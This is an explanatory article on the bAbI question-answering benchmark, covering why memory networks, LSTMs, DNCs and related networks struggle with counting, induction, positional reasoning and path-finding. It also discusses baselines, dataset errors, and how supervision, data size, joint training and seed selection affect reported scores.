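# Where Question-Answering Networks Fail on Synthetic Reasoning Tasks: Counting, Induction, Path-Finding and Positional Reasoning

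## The benchmark and the networks tested on it

The bAbI tasks are twenty sets of short computer-generated stories with questions about them. Each set tests one reasoning skill, such as finding a fact, counting objects or working out a route. Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook AI Research introduced the tasks in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) to find out what a question-answering network can and cannot do. The tasks soon became a standard test for neural networks with a memory, which store what they read and can return to it.

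Most of these networks quickly learned to answer questions that depend on a single sentence. They had far more trouble with four other tasks: counting, basic induction (inferring a property of one thing from a similar thing), positional reasoning about where shapes lie, and path-finding between rooms. Judging a score on any of the four requires knowing how the stories are generated, what counts as a pass and how the networks process a story.

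### One skill per task

Weston and colleagues modeled the bAbI tasks on software testing, in which programmers check a large program with many small tests, each exercising one function, so that they can trace a failure to the faulty part. Each bAbI task is meant to test one skill with as little as possible of the others mixed in. Weston and colleagues wanted success or failure on a task to give unequivocal feedback on a system's capabilities. Older reading tests, such as school science exams or the 660 stories of MCTest, require several abilities in a single question, including resolving pronouns, deduction and common sense, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of them was lacking.

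The stories come from a simulated world that resembles an old text-adventure game. It holds people, places and objects, each with a state, such as where it is, what it carries and whether it is hungry. A program picks actions such as going somewhere or getting, dropping and giving an object, and it keeps the story coherent by, for example, preventing anyone from picking up what someone else already holds. The raw story is a list of commands like "joe go playground", which a simple grammar turns into varied English ("get" may come out as "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took"). Because the program tracks the state of the world, it can work out the right answer to every question without human labelling. Weston and colleagues report a vocabulary of about 150 words and typically four people, six places and three objects per task.

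Facebook also released a generator for making new stories. Its documentation, *bAbI tasks*, describes a record of what a reader could know after each line and which line supplied that knowledge. The program uses this record to identify the supporting facts, the sentences needed to answer a question, and writes their line numbers next to the answer in the data file. The released code is a rewrite of the original and cannot reproduce the published dataset exactly, although its developers found that scores come out very similar. It also has settings that change the difficulty, including one that makes path-finding questions three steps long, so a score on regenerated data means little without the settings.

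Each answer is one word or a list of words and is scored as right or wrong. The stories contain no noise, so a person who reads the language could in principle answer every question. Weston and colleagues also released the tasks in Hindi and in a version with the English words shuffled so that humans can't read it. A network that learns only from the stories should do about equally well on all three versions, while one that relies on outside knowledge of English should do better on the original English.

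For each task, the 2015 experiments used 1,000 training and 1,000 test questions. A network passed a task if it answered at least 95% of the test questions correctly. Weston and colleagues call both the 95% threshold and the 1,000 training questions arbitrary in a footnote. Later work mostly kept the threshold, counting a task as failed if test error exceeded 5%, and added a second version of the data with 10,000 training questions per task.

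The threshold is convenient but rather crude. An LSTM, a type of network described below, scored 94% on one of the pronoun tasks in 2015 and 8% on path-finding, and each counts as one failed task. Chance can also decide whether a network passes. If its true accuracy is 95% and the 1,000 test questions are independent, its measured score will typically differ from 95% by about 0.7 points, so scores of 94.6% and 95.3% may reflect the same true accuracy. A count of failed tasks is therefore a better comparison between networks when it also notes how many scores were close to the threshold.

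Under the benchmark's rules, a single model should be tested on all twenty tasks without separate tuning for each. Hand-written solutions defeat the purpose, because the tasks are meant to test learning. Weston and colleagues argue that a network that solves every task may still be far from full reasoning, but one that fails a task will probably fail on real problems that need the same kind of reasoning.

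Researchers still use the bAbI stories. Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, call bAbI a widely used benchmark and use it to test a language model coupled to a logic solver. BABILong, a 2024 benchmark, scatters bAbI sentences through long stretches of unrelated book text to test how language models cope with length. A BABILong score may not cover any of the four hard tasks. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) evaluates only tasks 1 to 5. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) concentrates on task 3, in which each question needs three supporting facts, because even frontier language models still had room to improve on it.

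### Five sample stories

Task 1 is fact lookup. In the sample from Weston and colleagues, Mary went to the bathroom, John moved to the hallway, and then Mary travelled to the office. The question is where Mary is, and the answer is the office. A solver has to find the sentences about Mary and choose the later one, which contains the answer word.

In the sample for task 7, counting, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, gets the milk and takes an apple. The question is how many objects he is holding, and the answer is two. The word "two" does not appear in the story. Every sentence changes the count, and dropping the football lowers it.

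Task 16 tests basic induction. For example, a story states that Lily is a swan and is white, Bernhard is green, and Greg is a swan, then asks what color Greg is. The correct answer is white, because the only other swan in the story is white. This is a guess by analogy rather than a deduction. It requires three supporting facts: Greg's species, another animal of that species, and that animal's color.

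In the story for task 17, positional reasoning, a triangle is to the right of a blue square, a red square is on top of the blue square, and a red sphere is to the right of the blue square. One question asks whether the red sphere is to the right of the blue square, which the story states directly. The other asks whether the red square is to the left of the triangle. No sentence mentions both shapes, but the red square is directly above the blue square and the triangle is to the right of the blue square, so the red square is to the left of the triangle and the answer is yes.

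Task 19 is path-finding. The sample has four sentences about rooms, and the first question is how to get from the den to the kitchen. Two of the sentences matter for this question. They state that the kitchen is north of the hallway and that the den is east of the hallway, so the answer is west, then north. The solver has to discover that the hallway joins the two rooms, convert "east of" into a step west, and give both directions in the right order. The other two sentences are for a second question about a different pair of rooms.

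### How a memory network answers

A memory network stores each sentence of the story as a vector, a list of numbers, and reads from that store before it answers. Each read is called a hop. The original memory network, from 2014, makes two hops. In the first, it scores every stored sentence against the question and keeps the best one. In the second, it scores them all again against the question and the chosen sentence together, and keeps another. The last step, the readout, ranks every word in the vocabulary given the question and the two chosen sentences, and the top word is the answer.

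For the bAbI paper, Weston and colleagues extended this design in three ways. The network could determine how many hops to make, up to ten, and output several words. It could take account of short word sequences, where the original used only an unordered bag of words, and it had a more flexible matching function. All of these versions need strong supervision, meaning training data that mark the supporting facts for each question.

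Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015) removed that requirement in *End-To-End Memory Networks*. The usual training method passes the error on the answer backwards through every step of the calculation, but it cannot easily get through an all-or-nothing choice such as picking the single best sentence. Their network instead uses a weighted mixture of all the sentences, so it learns from question-answer pairs alone (weak supervision).

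The calculation goes as follows. The network turns each sentence $i$ into two vectors, $m_i$ for matching and $c_i$ for content, by adding up learned vectors for its words. It turns the question into a vector $u^1$ in the same way. At hop $k$ it compares the current state $u^k$ with every sentence by taking the inner product, a single number that is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then converts these match scores into weights that are positive and add up to one:

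$$p_i^k = \frac{e^{u^k \cdot m_i}}{\sum_j e^{u^k \cdot m_j}}$$

The result of the read is the weighted sum of the content vectors:

$$o^k = \sum_i p_i^k \, c_i$$

The network adds this result to its state, and the new state is what it compares with the sentences at the next hop:

$$u^{k+1} = u^k + o^k$$

After the last hop, $K$, the readout multiplies the final state by a learned matrix $W$ and applies softmax once more, which gives a probability for every possible answer:

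$$\hat{a} = \mathrm{Softmax}(W u^{K+1})$$

In the full model, the matching and content vectors also differ from hop to hop. To limit the number of parameters, Sukhbaatar and colleagues usually use the content vectors of one hop as the matching vectors of the next.

Some details of the network matter for the hard tasks. Summing word vectors loses word order, so "the den is east of the hallway" and "the hallway is east of the den" would be represented identically. Sukhbaatar and colleagues fix this by weighting each word's vector according to the word's place in the sentence. They also add a learned vector for the sentence's age, counted backwards from the question, without which the network could not distinguish an old location from a new one. The standard model makes three hops and stores only the 50 most recent sentences, although some stories have as many as 320. It can only choose its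 answer from a fixed list. For tasks with several answer words, each combination is a single entry, such as "west, north".

Sukhbaatar and colleagues print the weights for a fact-lookup story that ends with the question "Where is John?". The network correctly answered "bathroom".

| Sentence | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel went to the bathroom. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Mary travelled to the hallway. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
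| John went to the bedroom. | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| John travelled to the bathroom. | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mary went to the office. | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the first hop, nearly all the weight falls on the two sentences about John, with somewhat more on the newer one. The network adds a blend of the two to its state, roughly three parts bathroom sentence to two parts bedroom sentence. The second hop then gives the bathroom sentence a weight of 0.98 and the bedroom sentence 0.02. The ratio of two softmax weights depends only on the difference between their match scores, which grows from about 0.5 at the first hop to about 4 at the second. At the third hop the weights stay the same, except that 0.03 moves to the sentence about Daniel's trip to the bathroom. This does no harm here because that sentence ends in the same room.

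A question like this strictly needs just one good read, which the extra hops sharpen. In a second printed example, from the task with two supporting facts, the hops do separate jobs. The question is where the milk is. At the first two hops the weight goes to the sentence in which John took the milk (0.88, then 1.00). At the third it shifts entirely to the sentence in which John moved to the hallway, and the network answers "hallway". That sentence shares no content word with the question, so the network can find it only because an earlier read put something about John into its state. Sukhbaatar and colleagues chose these stories as illustrations, so error rates are needed to show how often the network succeeds.

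### The other network families

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the story word by word and stores its information about it in one internal state of fixed size, with no separate store of sentences. Learned gates control what the state takes in, drops and passes on.

The differentiable neural computer (DNC), which DeepMind published in 2016 in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, connects a neural network to an external memory that it can read from and write to. Wayne and Graves (2016), in *Differentiable neural computers*, compare the network to a computer's processor. The network can search the memory by content or follow links that record the order in which it wrote things.

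The recurrent entity network does most of its work while reading the story rather than when answering the question. In *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016) gave it between 5 and 20 memory slots, ideally one for each person or thing in the story. Each slot has a gate that opens when a sentence concerns its subject, so when Mary walks into the garden with a ball, the slots for Mary and the ball both change. The network should then need to read the slots only once to answer the question. With 10,000 training questions per task, it was the first network to pass all twenty.

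*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer, the family of networks behind today's language models, which does not read text step by step as an LSTM does. A transformer has a vector for every position in the text, and each layer updates all of them at once. The update is much the same as a memory network's hop, with a match, a softmax and a weighted sum, except that every position has its own query, while a memory network has one only for the question.

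Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, trained a standard transformer from scratch on each of the twenty bAbI tasks, with 10,000 questions per task, and it failed ten of them. Their variant, which applies one layer repeatedly instead of stacking different layers, failed none.

### The scores of 2015

Weston and colleagues measured the following test accuracies with 1,000 training questions per task. The memory network is their best version, which uses all three extensions and, unlike the LSTM, had the advantage of marked supporting facts.

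| Task | LSTM (%) | Memory network, strong supervision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: fact lookup | 50 | 100 |
| 7: counting | 49 | 85 |
| 16: basic induction | 23 | 100 |
| 17: positional reasoning | 51 | 65 |
| 19: path-finding | 8 | 36 |

The LSTM failed all twenty tasks, including fact lookup, so its 8% on path-finding is weak evidence about path-finding in particular. The memory network's failures are more informative because it scored 100% on fact lookup but fell short of the pass mark by 10 points on counting, 30 on positional reasoning and 59 on path-finding.

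Such a gap may mean that the network lacks a mechanism, an operation it would have to carry out internally. Weston and colleagues believed that a search procedure was missing for positional reasoning and path-finding. But some gaps in the same experiments had simpler causes. The original memory network scored 0% on path-finding because it could output only one word and the answers have two. Multi-word answers and a variable number of hops raised accuracy only to 9%, so the one-word limit explains the zero but very little of the remaining gap. On induction, the original network scored 27% because two hops cannot collect three sentences, and the same changes raised accuracy to 100%. Accuracy on counting reached the passing level once the training set grew to 10,000 questions. A score of 65% or 36% alone is compatible with any of these explanations.

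## Reference scores: guessing, word-matching and hand-written solvers

To judge a score on one of the hard tasks, a reader needs to know the floor, which is the score a system can reach without the skill the task tests, and the ceiling, which is the score of a system that reads every sentence correctly and reasons without mistakes. The floor varies a great deal between tasks, and the ceiling is sometimes below 100% because a few of the released answers are wrong.

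### Chance levels

A network that has learned how often each answer occurs, but nothing about the stories, does best by always giving the most common answer. If all the answers are equally common, it will score one divided by the number of answers. Positional questions have two possible answers (yes and no), so chance is 50%. Induction questions have four (green, white, yellow and gray), so chance is 25%.

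A path-finding answer is two moves, each north, south, east or west, so there are sixteen combinations. Four of them, such as north and then south, lead back to the starting room and can never be correct. Twelve remain, including repeated moves like "north, north", so chance is one in twelve, or 8.3%. The LSTM scored 8% in 2015, about the same as guessing.

The answers to counting questions are words such as "none", "one" and "two", and some are more common than others, so the number of options does not determine how well guessing can do. The baseline is the test score from always giving the most common answer in the training file. A good estimate is 48%, the score of a network that Kaushik and Lipton trained on the questions without the stories, in an experiment described below. A question like "How many objects is Mary carrying?" gives almost no hint of the number, so such a network can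 do little except repeat the most common answer.

A guesser's score also varies by luck. With 1,000 independent test questions, the standard deviation is about 1.6 points on tasks where chance accuracy is 50% and 0.9 points on path-finding. The LSTM's scores of 51% on positional reasoning and 23% on induction are therefore consistent with guessing.

These floors explain why the same raw score can mean very different things. In 2015 the LSTM scored 50% on fact lookup, 49% on counting and 51% on positional reasoning. Fact-lookup stories typically have six places, so chance there is about 17%, and 50% is well above it. The other two scores are at the floor. A simple formula puts the tasks on one scale. Suppose a network knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance $g$ of guessing right. Its expected accuracy is $p = k + (1-k)g$, which gives

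$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

For the LSTM, $k$ is about 40% on fact lookup and 2% on each of the other two tasks. A score of 50% on path-finding would give a $k$ of 45%. The formula is approximate, because real networks can also rule out some answers and guess among the others, but it gives a fairer comparison than the raw scores.

### A classifier that matches words

Weston and colleagues included a baseline that does no reasoning in steps. Their N-gram classifier takes every story sentence that shares at least one word with the question, collects the short word sequences in those sentences without regard to where they came from, and feeds them to a linear classifier that picks a one-word answer. (Using all the sentences gave worse results.)

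| Task | Chance (%) | N-gram classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7: counting | about 48 | 52 |
| 16: basic induction | 25 | 43 |
| 17: positional reasoning | 50 | 46 |
| 19: path-finding | 8 | 0 |

Only the induction score is clearly above chance. The classifier can rule out any color that the story doesn't mention, without comparing animals. Like the original memory network, it scores 0% on path-finding because it can give only one word, so chance is the better baseline for that task.

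### Hiding the question or the story

A classifier like this finds only the shortcuts its designers thought to include. A partial-input test can reveal others by training an ordinary network with either the question or the story made uninformative, so the network's score can't depend on relating the two.

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested a three-hop key-value memory network, a later variant of the end-to-end memory network, on question-only and story-only versions of all twenty bAbI tasks. They made the question-only version by randomizing the stories, and the story-only version by keeping each story with its correct answer but attaching a random question.

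| Task | Full input (%) | Question only (%) | Story only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fact lookup | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 7: counting | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| 16: basic induction | 48 | 26 | 47 |
| 17: positional reasoning | 57 | 48 | 48 |
| 19: path-finding | 30 | 10 | 21 |

The question-only scores are close to the chance levels calculated above, which suggests that the answers to the induction, positional and path-finding questions are spread fairly evenly. The story-only scores are more worrying. On counting, a network that never saw the real question still got 85%, probably because the person the questions ask about also does most of the picking up and dropping, so a running total for the whole story is usually right. On induction, seeing the real question raised the score by only one point. On path-finding, the story-only score was more than double the chance score, presumably because the direction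 words in the story make some routes more likely than others.

Several of the other tasks have the same weakness. On task 20 (agents' motivations), the story-only network got 100%. On task 18 (size reasoning), the question-only network got 91%, against 93% with the full input. On task 3 (three supporting facts), the story-only network got 60%, while the network given the real questions got 39%.

Kaushik and Lipton's network ignored word order, which probably lowered its full-input scores on positional reasoning and path-finding. A stronger network might score higher from the story alone. The test also misses any shortcut that uses a little of both inputs, such as looking for the last sentence that mentions the person in the question. So a low partial-input score doesn't rule out shortcuts, though a high one is good evidence of them.

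Researchers who test language models still run into the same problem. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of 16 language models to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word. They chose the words so that each count was well represented, but a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word. Word length alone therefore predicted the count correctly 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common count. Only 2 of the 16 models gave a higher score than the best predictor that used just the word and the letter.

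Matching the lengths left two other shortcuts. About half of the questions with the answer three asked about the letter "e", and words without any repeated letter always had a count of one. In tests with three worked examples in the prompt, 14 of the 16 models scored above the floor only after Acharya and colleagues had removed these shortcuts too. Length would probably also hint at the answer in new bAbI counting stories with balanced answers, since a person needs at least three pick-ups to end up holding three objects. The share of the most common answer would then be too low a floor, so it would be sensible to add a predictor that sees only the length of the story.

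### Solvers written by hand

The upper reference score comes from systems in which people supply the reasoning. These systems don't count as solutions to the benchmark, but their scores show how many of the questions can be answered from the story.

Lee, He and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, built a hand-written solver because the scores of trained networks don't show whether an error came from misreading a sentence or from reasoning badly after reading it correctly. A standard parser first turned every sentence into a relation between named things, and it made no mistakes because the vocabulary is so small and the grammar so regular. Vector operations that Lee and colleagues had designed by hand then worked only on these relations.

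For example, suppose Mary gets the football and then travels to the garden. The solver gives each of the three a vector of length one, $f$ for the football, $m$ for Mary and $g$ for the garden. It stores "the football belongs to Mary" as the matrix $fm^\top$ and "Mary belongs to the garden" as $mg^\top$. To find the football, it multiplies the two:

$$(fm^\top)(mg^\top) = f(m^\top m)g^\top = fg^\top$$

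The middle term disappears because the inner product of a unit vector with itself is one. The result has the same form as a stored fact and means that the football is in the garden. Counting needs the same kind of tracking, plus a tally of what a person holds at the end. Path-finding and positional reasoning use matrices that represent directions.

The solver got every test question right on eighteen of the twenty tasks, including counting, positional reasoning and path-finding. It missed 0.2% of the questions on task 5 and 0.5% on induction, where some stories contain conflicting evidence about a species' color. Lee and colleagues had not used the answers to tune the solver, so they could also run it on the training questions, and the results were almost identical. The Neural Reasoner, a trained network from the same year, had reached 97.9% on positional reasoning and 87.0% on path-finding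 with 10,000 training questions.

So when a network gets 65% on positional reasoning, the questions are not at fault. A researcher can find out whether the network misreads or misreasons by giving either the reading or the reasoning to a different system. Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023), in *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, did this with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. In one condition, GPT-3 answered the questions itself after seeing a few examples. In another, it only translated sentences into facts, such as that the kitchen is south of the bathroom, and a logic program with hand-written rules worked out the answer.

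| Task | GPT-3 alone (%) | GPT-3 with written-out reasoning (%) | GPT-3 and logic rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: counting | 90.6 | 88.6 | 100 |
| 16: basic induction | 90.8 | 97.5 | 100 |
| 17: positional reasoning | 66.0 | 70.8 | 100 |
| 19: path-finding | 21.0 | 28.7 | 100 |

GPT-3 could evidently extract the facts, so most of its path-finding errors must have arisen after reading. The comparison is imperfect because the translation prompts asked for a fixed format and supplied worked examples, and a model may extract facts less accurately when it also has to produce an answer. This version of GPT-3 is also old, so its scores are no guide to current models, though the method of separating reading errors from later ones still applies to them.

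A system with hand-written parts can still score poorly. Weston and colleagues also tested a conventional language-processing pipeline that used hand-built features, outside training data and marked supporting facts. It got 69% on counting, 24% on induction, 61% on positional reasoning and 49% on path-finding. A system has to read the text exactly and have exact rules to serve as a ceiling.

The system in Mitra and Baral's *Addressing a Question Answering Challenge* learns part of its reasoning. It parses the sentences, translates them into statements about events and times, and then searches for logical rules that explain the training answers. One such rule is that a person who takes an object carries it from then on, and a built-in principle keeps that true until some event ends it. For each task, Mitra and Baral specified by hand what sort of conditions and conclusions a rule could contain.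 For path-finding, the system could also use rules from task 4, such as that X is east of Y whenever Y is west of X. For positional reasoning, it was given the supporting facts.

Mitra and Baral's solver answered every question correctly on nineteen tasks but got 93.6% on basic induction, just below the pass mark. No set of rules within the permitted forms fitted all the induction stories in the training data, so Mitra and Baral ignored the stories that caused the failure and kept one rule, that an animal has the color of another animal of its species. This rule gives two answers when a species has two colors. The best memory network of 2015 got 100% on the same task. A hand-written solver therefore shows the highest achievable score on induction only if its author has worked out how the benchmark resolves conflicting evidence.

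### Wrong answers in task 5

Task 5 has sentences with a giver, an object and a receiver, and asks about one of the three. It is not one of the hard tasks, but it shows that a hand-written solver can expose mistakes in the dataset besides setting a ceiling. Lee and colleagues traced their solver's errors on this task to the released answers. In the eighth training story and in test stories 63 and 186, the marked answer was based on an earlier handover instead of the latest one.

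Ball (2017), in *Using NLU in Context for Question Answering*, found the same training story with a system built on hand-defined word meanings, and printed it line by line. In line 10, Bill hands the apple to Jeff. Jeff puts the apple down, and in line 13 Bill passes him the football. The next question is what Bill gave to Jeff. The marked answer is "apple", with line 10 as the supporting fact. The usual rule elsewhere in the task is that the latest event counts, which would make the answer "football". Ball argues that a person would name both objects.

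Mitra and Baral also found two wrong answers in the test set and reported their score on a corrected copy. Yang and colleagues disagreed with the marked answers on two questions, both in task 5, though they call them ambiguous rather than wrong. Two questions in 1,000 is 0.2%, exactly how far Lee and colleagues' solver fell short of 100%. A solver makes so few mistakes that a person can check each one, and every step can be traced, so errors in the test set are easy to find. The same two disagreements would look like ordinary errors in a trained network's results.

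The two questions with wrong answers in the test set hardly affect whether a network reaches the 95% pass mark, but they matter when comparing scores near 100%. A network that scores 100% on the uncorrected test set has done no better than one that scores 99.8%, because the extra 0.2% comes from matching the two wrong answers.

### One network between floor and ceiling

The table below applies the formula for $k$ to the four scores of the best memory network of 2015. It first uses chance as the floor, then uses chance or the best partial-input score, whichever is higher. The ceiling is 100% on all four tasks.

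| Task | Chance (%) | Best partial input (%) | Network (%) | Distance covered from chance | Distance covered from the higher floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: counting | about 48 | 85 | 85 | 71% | 0% |
| 16: basic induction | 25 | 47 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 17: positional reasoning | 50 | 48 | 65 | 30% | 30% |
| 19: path-finding | 8 | 21 | 36 | 30% | 19% |

The memory network's 85% on counting is less impressive than it looks, because a different network matched it when given only the story. The match doesn't prove that the memory network ignored the question, but it does mean that a network could reach 85% without keeping track of who holds what. On induction, the memory network scores far higher than either guessing or the story-only network.

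The network's raw accuracies on positional reasoning and path-finding are 29 points apart, but on both tasks it covered 30% of the distance from chance to the ceiling. Measuring from the story-only floor instead of chance lowers the path-finding figure to 19%. The positional reasoning figure stays the same because neither partial input gave above-chance accuracy on that task.

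## Supervision, training data and random seeds

The same network can pass a task under one set of training conditions and fail it badly under another. Four conditions matter most: whether the training data mark the supporting facts, how many training questions there are, whether a network learns one task or all twenty, and the random starting point. On path-finding, each has moved at least one network's score by more than 30 points.

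### With and without marked facts

Weston and colleagues regarded a strongly supervised network's score as an upper bound for the same type of network with weak supervision. Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured the gap by training the best memory network of 2015 without the marked facts. Because that network makes a hard selection of sentences, it still needed some guide to the right ones. They used a heuristic that required the first sentence to share a word with the question, and the second to share a word with the first sentence and a word with the answer.

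The table gives accuracies with 1,000 training questions per task. The last column is their own end-to-end network.

| Task | Strong supervision (%) | Same network, rule of thumb (%) | End-to-end memory network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fact lookup | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 2: two supporting facts | 100 | 57.2 | 91.7 |
| 3: three supporting facts | 100 | 23.6 | 59.7 |
| 7: counting | 85 | 63.9 | 82.7 |
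| 16: basic induction | 100 | 49.5 | 98.7 |
| 17: positional reasoning | 65 | 49.1 | 49.0 |
| 19: path-finding | 36 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Failed tasks, of 20 | 4 | 18 | 11 |

Without labels marking the supporting sentences, the original network passed only fact lookup and task 20 (agents' motivations). Part of the problem is the heuristic used in place of the labels, which covers two sentences when induction needs three. Increasing the training data to 10,000 questions per task reduced the network's mean error over the twenty tasks only from 40.2% to 39.2%. With the labels, the same increase raised accuracy from 65% to 75.4% on positional reasoning and from 36% to 68.1% on path-finding.

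The end-to-end network recovered nearly all the lost accuracy on counting and induction. On positional reasoning it stayed at chance, and on path-finding it reached about half the strongly supervised score. This comparison isolates the effect of supervision less well, because the two networks also differ in other ways and Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept the best of ten runs. But even the strongly supervised network did poorly on these two tasks. Strong supervision identifies which sentences to read but not how to combine them.

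### From 1,000 to 10,000 questions

The Neural Reasoner, which Peng, Lu and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Towards Neural Network-based Reasoning*, shows how much the amount of training data can matter. It turns the question and every sentence into vectors, then combines the question with each sentence separately to produce one updated question vector per sentence. A pooling step merges these into a single vector. The network does the combining and pooling twice before it answers. Peng and colleagues tested it only on positional reasoning and path-finding, which they considered the two hardest tasks.

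| Version of the Neural Reasoner | Positional, 1,000 (%) | Positional, 10,000 (%) | Path-finding, 1,000 (%) | Path-finding, 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reasoning layers | 66.4 | 97.9 | 17.3 | 87.0 |
| Two layers, no reconstruction | 59.6 | 69.3 | 12.3 | 54.2 |
| Three layers, deeper networks inside | 69.4 | 99.1 | 14.0 | 98.4 |

With 1,000 training questions, the network scores 17.3% on path-finding, just nine points above chance. The deeper version scores even lower with 1,000 questions but nearly solves the task with 10,000, so a low score at 1,000 doesn't show that the network can't find paths.

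The jump also depended on an extra training task, in which the Neural Reasoner reconstructs the original question and sentences from their vectors. Without this task, ten times the data raised positional reasoning by only about 10 points, to 69.3%. Peng and colleagues suspect that a single answer per question, drawn from at most twelve possibilities, is too weak a signal for learning good word vectors. Reconstruction needs no human labels, so it still counts as weak supervision, but it adds a training signal beyond question-answer pairs.

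The recurrent entity network depends just as heavily on the amount of training data. With 1,000 questions per task, Henaff and colleagues got 77.7% on counting, 46.8% on induction, 53.6% on positional reasoning and 9.6% on path-finding, the last two barely above chance. With 10,000, the network got at least 97.7% on all four. At 1,000 questions it failed more tasks than the end-to-end memory network (15 against 11), but at 10,000 it failed none, while the best memory network failed three. Henaff and colleagues stressed that the 1,000-question setting remained an open problem.

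Networks also learn from fewer examples than the nominal size of the training set suggests. Researchers usually hold out a tenth of the 10,000 training questions for validation, which leaves 9,000. *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering* (2016) reports that the positional reasoning file contains only 5,812 distinct examples.

### One task or all twenty

In joint training, one network learns from the stories of all twenty tasks mixed together. Dehghani and colleagues describe this as the benchmark's original idea, although Weston and colleagues got their main results by training a separate network for each task.

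Most papers after 2015 report test error instead of accuracy, so lower is better. The table gives the error with separate training first, then with joint training.

| Network | Questions per task | Counting (%) | Induction (%) | Positional (%) | Path-finding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network, strong supervision | 1,000 | 15 → 14 | 0 → 6 | 35 → 28 | 64 → 81 |
| End-to-end memory network | 1,000 | 17.3 → 18.3 | 1.3 → 2.7 | 51.0 → 40.4 | 82.8 → 88.0 |
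| End-to-end memory network | 10,000 | 3.7 → 6.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 40.7 → 41.8 | 66.5 → 75.7 |
| Recurrent entity network | 10,000 | 0 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 52.1 | 0.5 → 11.7 | 2.3 → 63.0 |

Path-finding got worse in all four rows. Positional reasoning improved in both rows with 1,000 questions, perhaps because stories from other tasks help a network learn the language when it has few examples. (The end-to-end network also used larger vectors for joint training.)

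The entity network's error changed most between separate and joint training, rising from 2.3% to 63.0% on path-finding and from 0.2% to 52.1% on induction. The first system to pass all twenty tasks was therefore twenty separate networks, each of which Henaff and colleagues had chosen from ten runs. They chose the joint network from five runs, so the two sets of scores differ in the number of runs as well as the training mix. The number of runs can't account for the gap on path-finding, though, since the five joint runs averaged 70.4% error with a spread of 6.1 points.

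Published comparisons often mix scores from joint and separate training. The main table of Henaff and colleagues compares their separately trained network with the DNC's joint scores, because no separate scores existed for the DNC. Peng and colleagues list the end-to-end memory network at 59.6% on positional reasoning and 17.2% on path-finding with 1,000 questions. The first is its joint score and the second is its separate score. This favors the competitor, but no single network achieved both scores. *Multi-layer Relation Networks* (2018) points out that Adaptive Memory Networks, another system that solved all twenty tasks, used different training settings for different types of task and so probably didn't train jointly.

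### The best of ten runs

Training starts from random weights, and on some tasks these determine whether the network learns anything. Sukhbaatar and colleagues noticed that their network failed badly on a task in some runs but not in others, so they trained it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering* reports unstable accuracy on positional reasoning and two other tasks, and describes keeping the best of ten runs by validation error. Henaff and colleagues did the same, citing earlier practice.

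Training ten networks and keeping the best is fair, because the test questions play no part in the choice and anyone who needs one working network can do the same. But the published score then doesn't reflect the runs that failed.

The DNC results show how much is lost when only the best run is reported. Henaff and colleagues reprint DeepMind's averages over 20 joint runs alongside the best run. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, built a sparse DNC, which reads and writes only a few memory slots at a time, and trained it 15 times. They called a comparison of best runs "noisy" because there were so few runs, and also reported averages. All scores in the table are test errors after joint training with 10,000 questions per task.

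| Task | DNC, best run (%) | DNC, all runs (%) | Sparse DNC, best run (%) | Sparse DNC, all runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7: counting | 0.6 | 9.8 ± 7.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 ± 0.9 |
| 16: basic induction | 55.1 | 53.6 ± 1.9 | 54.1 | 53.0 ± 1.3 |
| 17: positional reasoning | 12.0 | 32.4 ± 8.0 | 0.3 | 12.4 ± 5.9 |
| 19: path-finding | 3.9 | 64.6 ± 37.4 | 1.2 | 30.8 ± 24.2 |
| Failed tasks, of 20 | 2 | 11.2 ± 5.4 | 1 | 4.1 ± 1.6 |

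On path-finding, the DNC's best run passes with an error of 3.9%, but the average error is 64.6%, with a standard deviation of 37.4 points. One standard deviation above the average is 102%, which is impossible, so the runs must be spread very unevenly and the average doesn't describe a typical run. If each run either learns the task, with an error of about 4%, or guesses, with an error of about 92%, then an average of 64.6% means that about 31% of runs succeed. The standard deviation would then be about 41 points, not far from the published figure.

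If a run succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With a success probability of $q = 0.31$ per run, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is about 98%. So a network that fails seven times out of ten will almost always look like a success if its developers report only the best run. Even a network that succeeds one time in ten would pass about 65% of the time.

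On induction, by contrast, the DNC's error was 53.6% with a spread of under 2 points, so every run failed in much the same way and a better seed would not have helped. The best run did slightly worse than the average, which can happen because researchers choose the best joint run by its error over all twenty tasks. Likewise, the entity network's best joint run had an error of 11.7% on positional reasoning, against an average of 8.8%.

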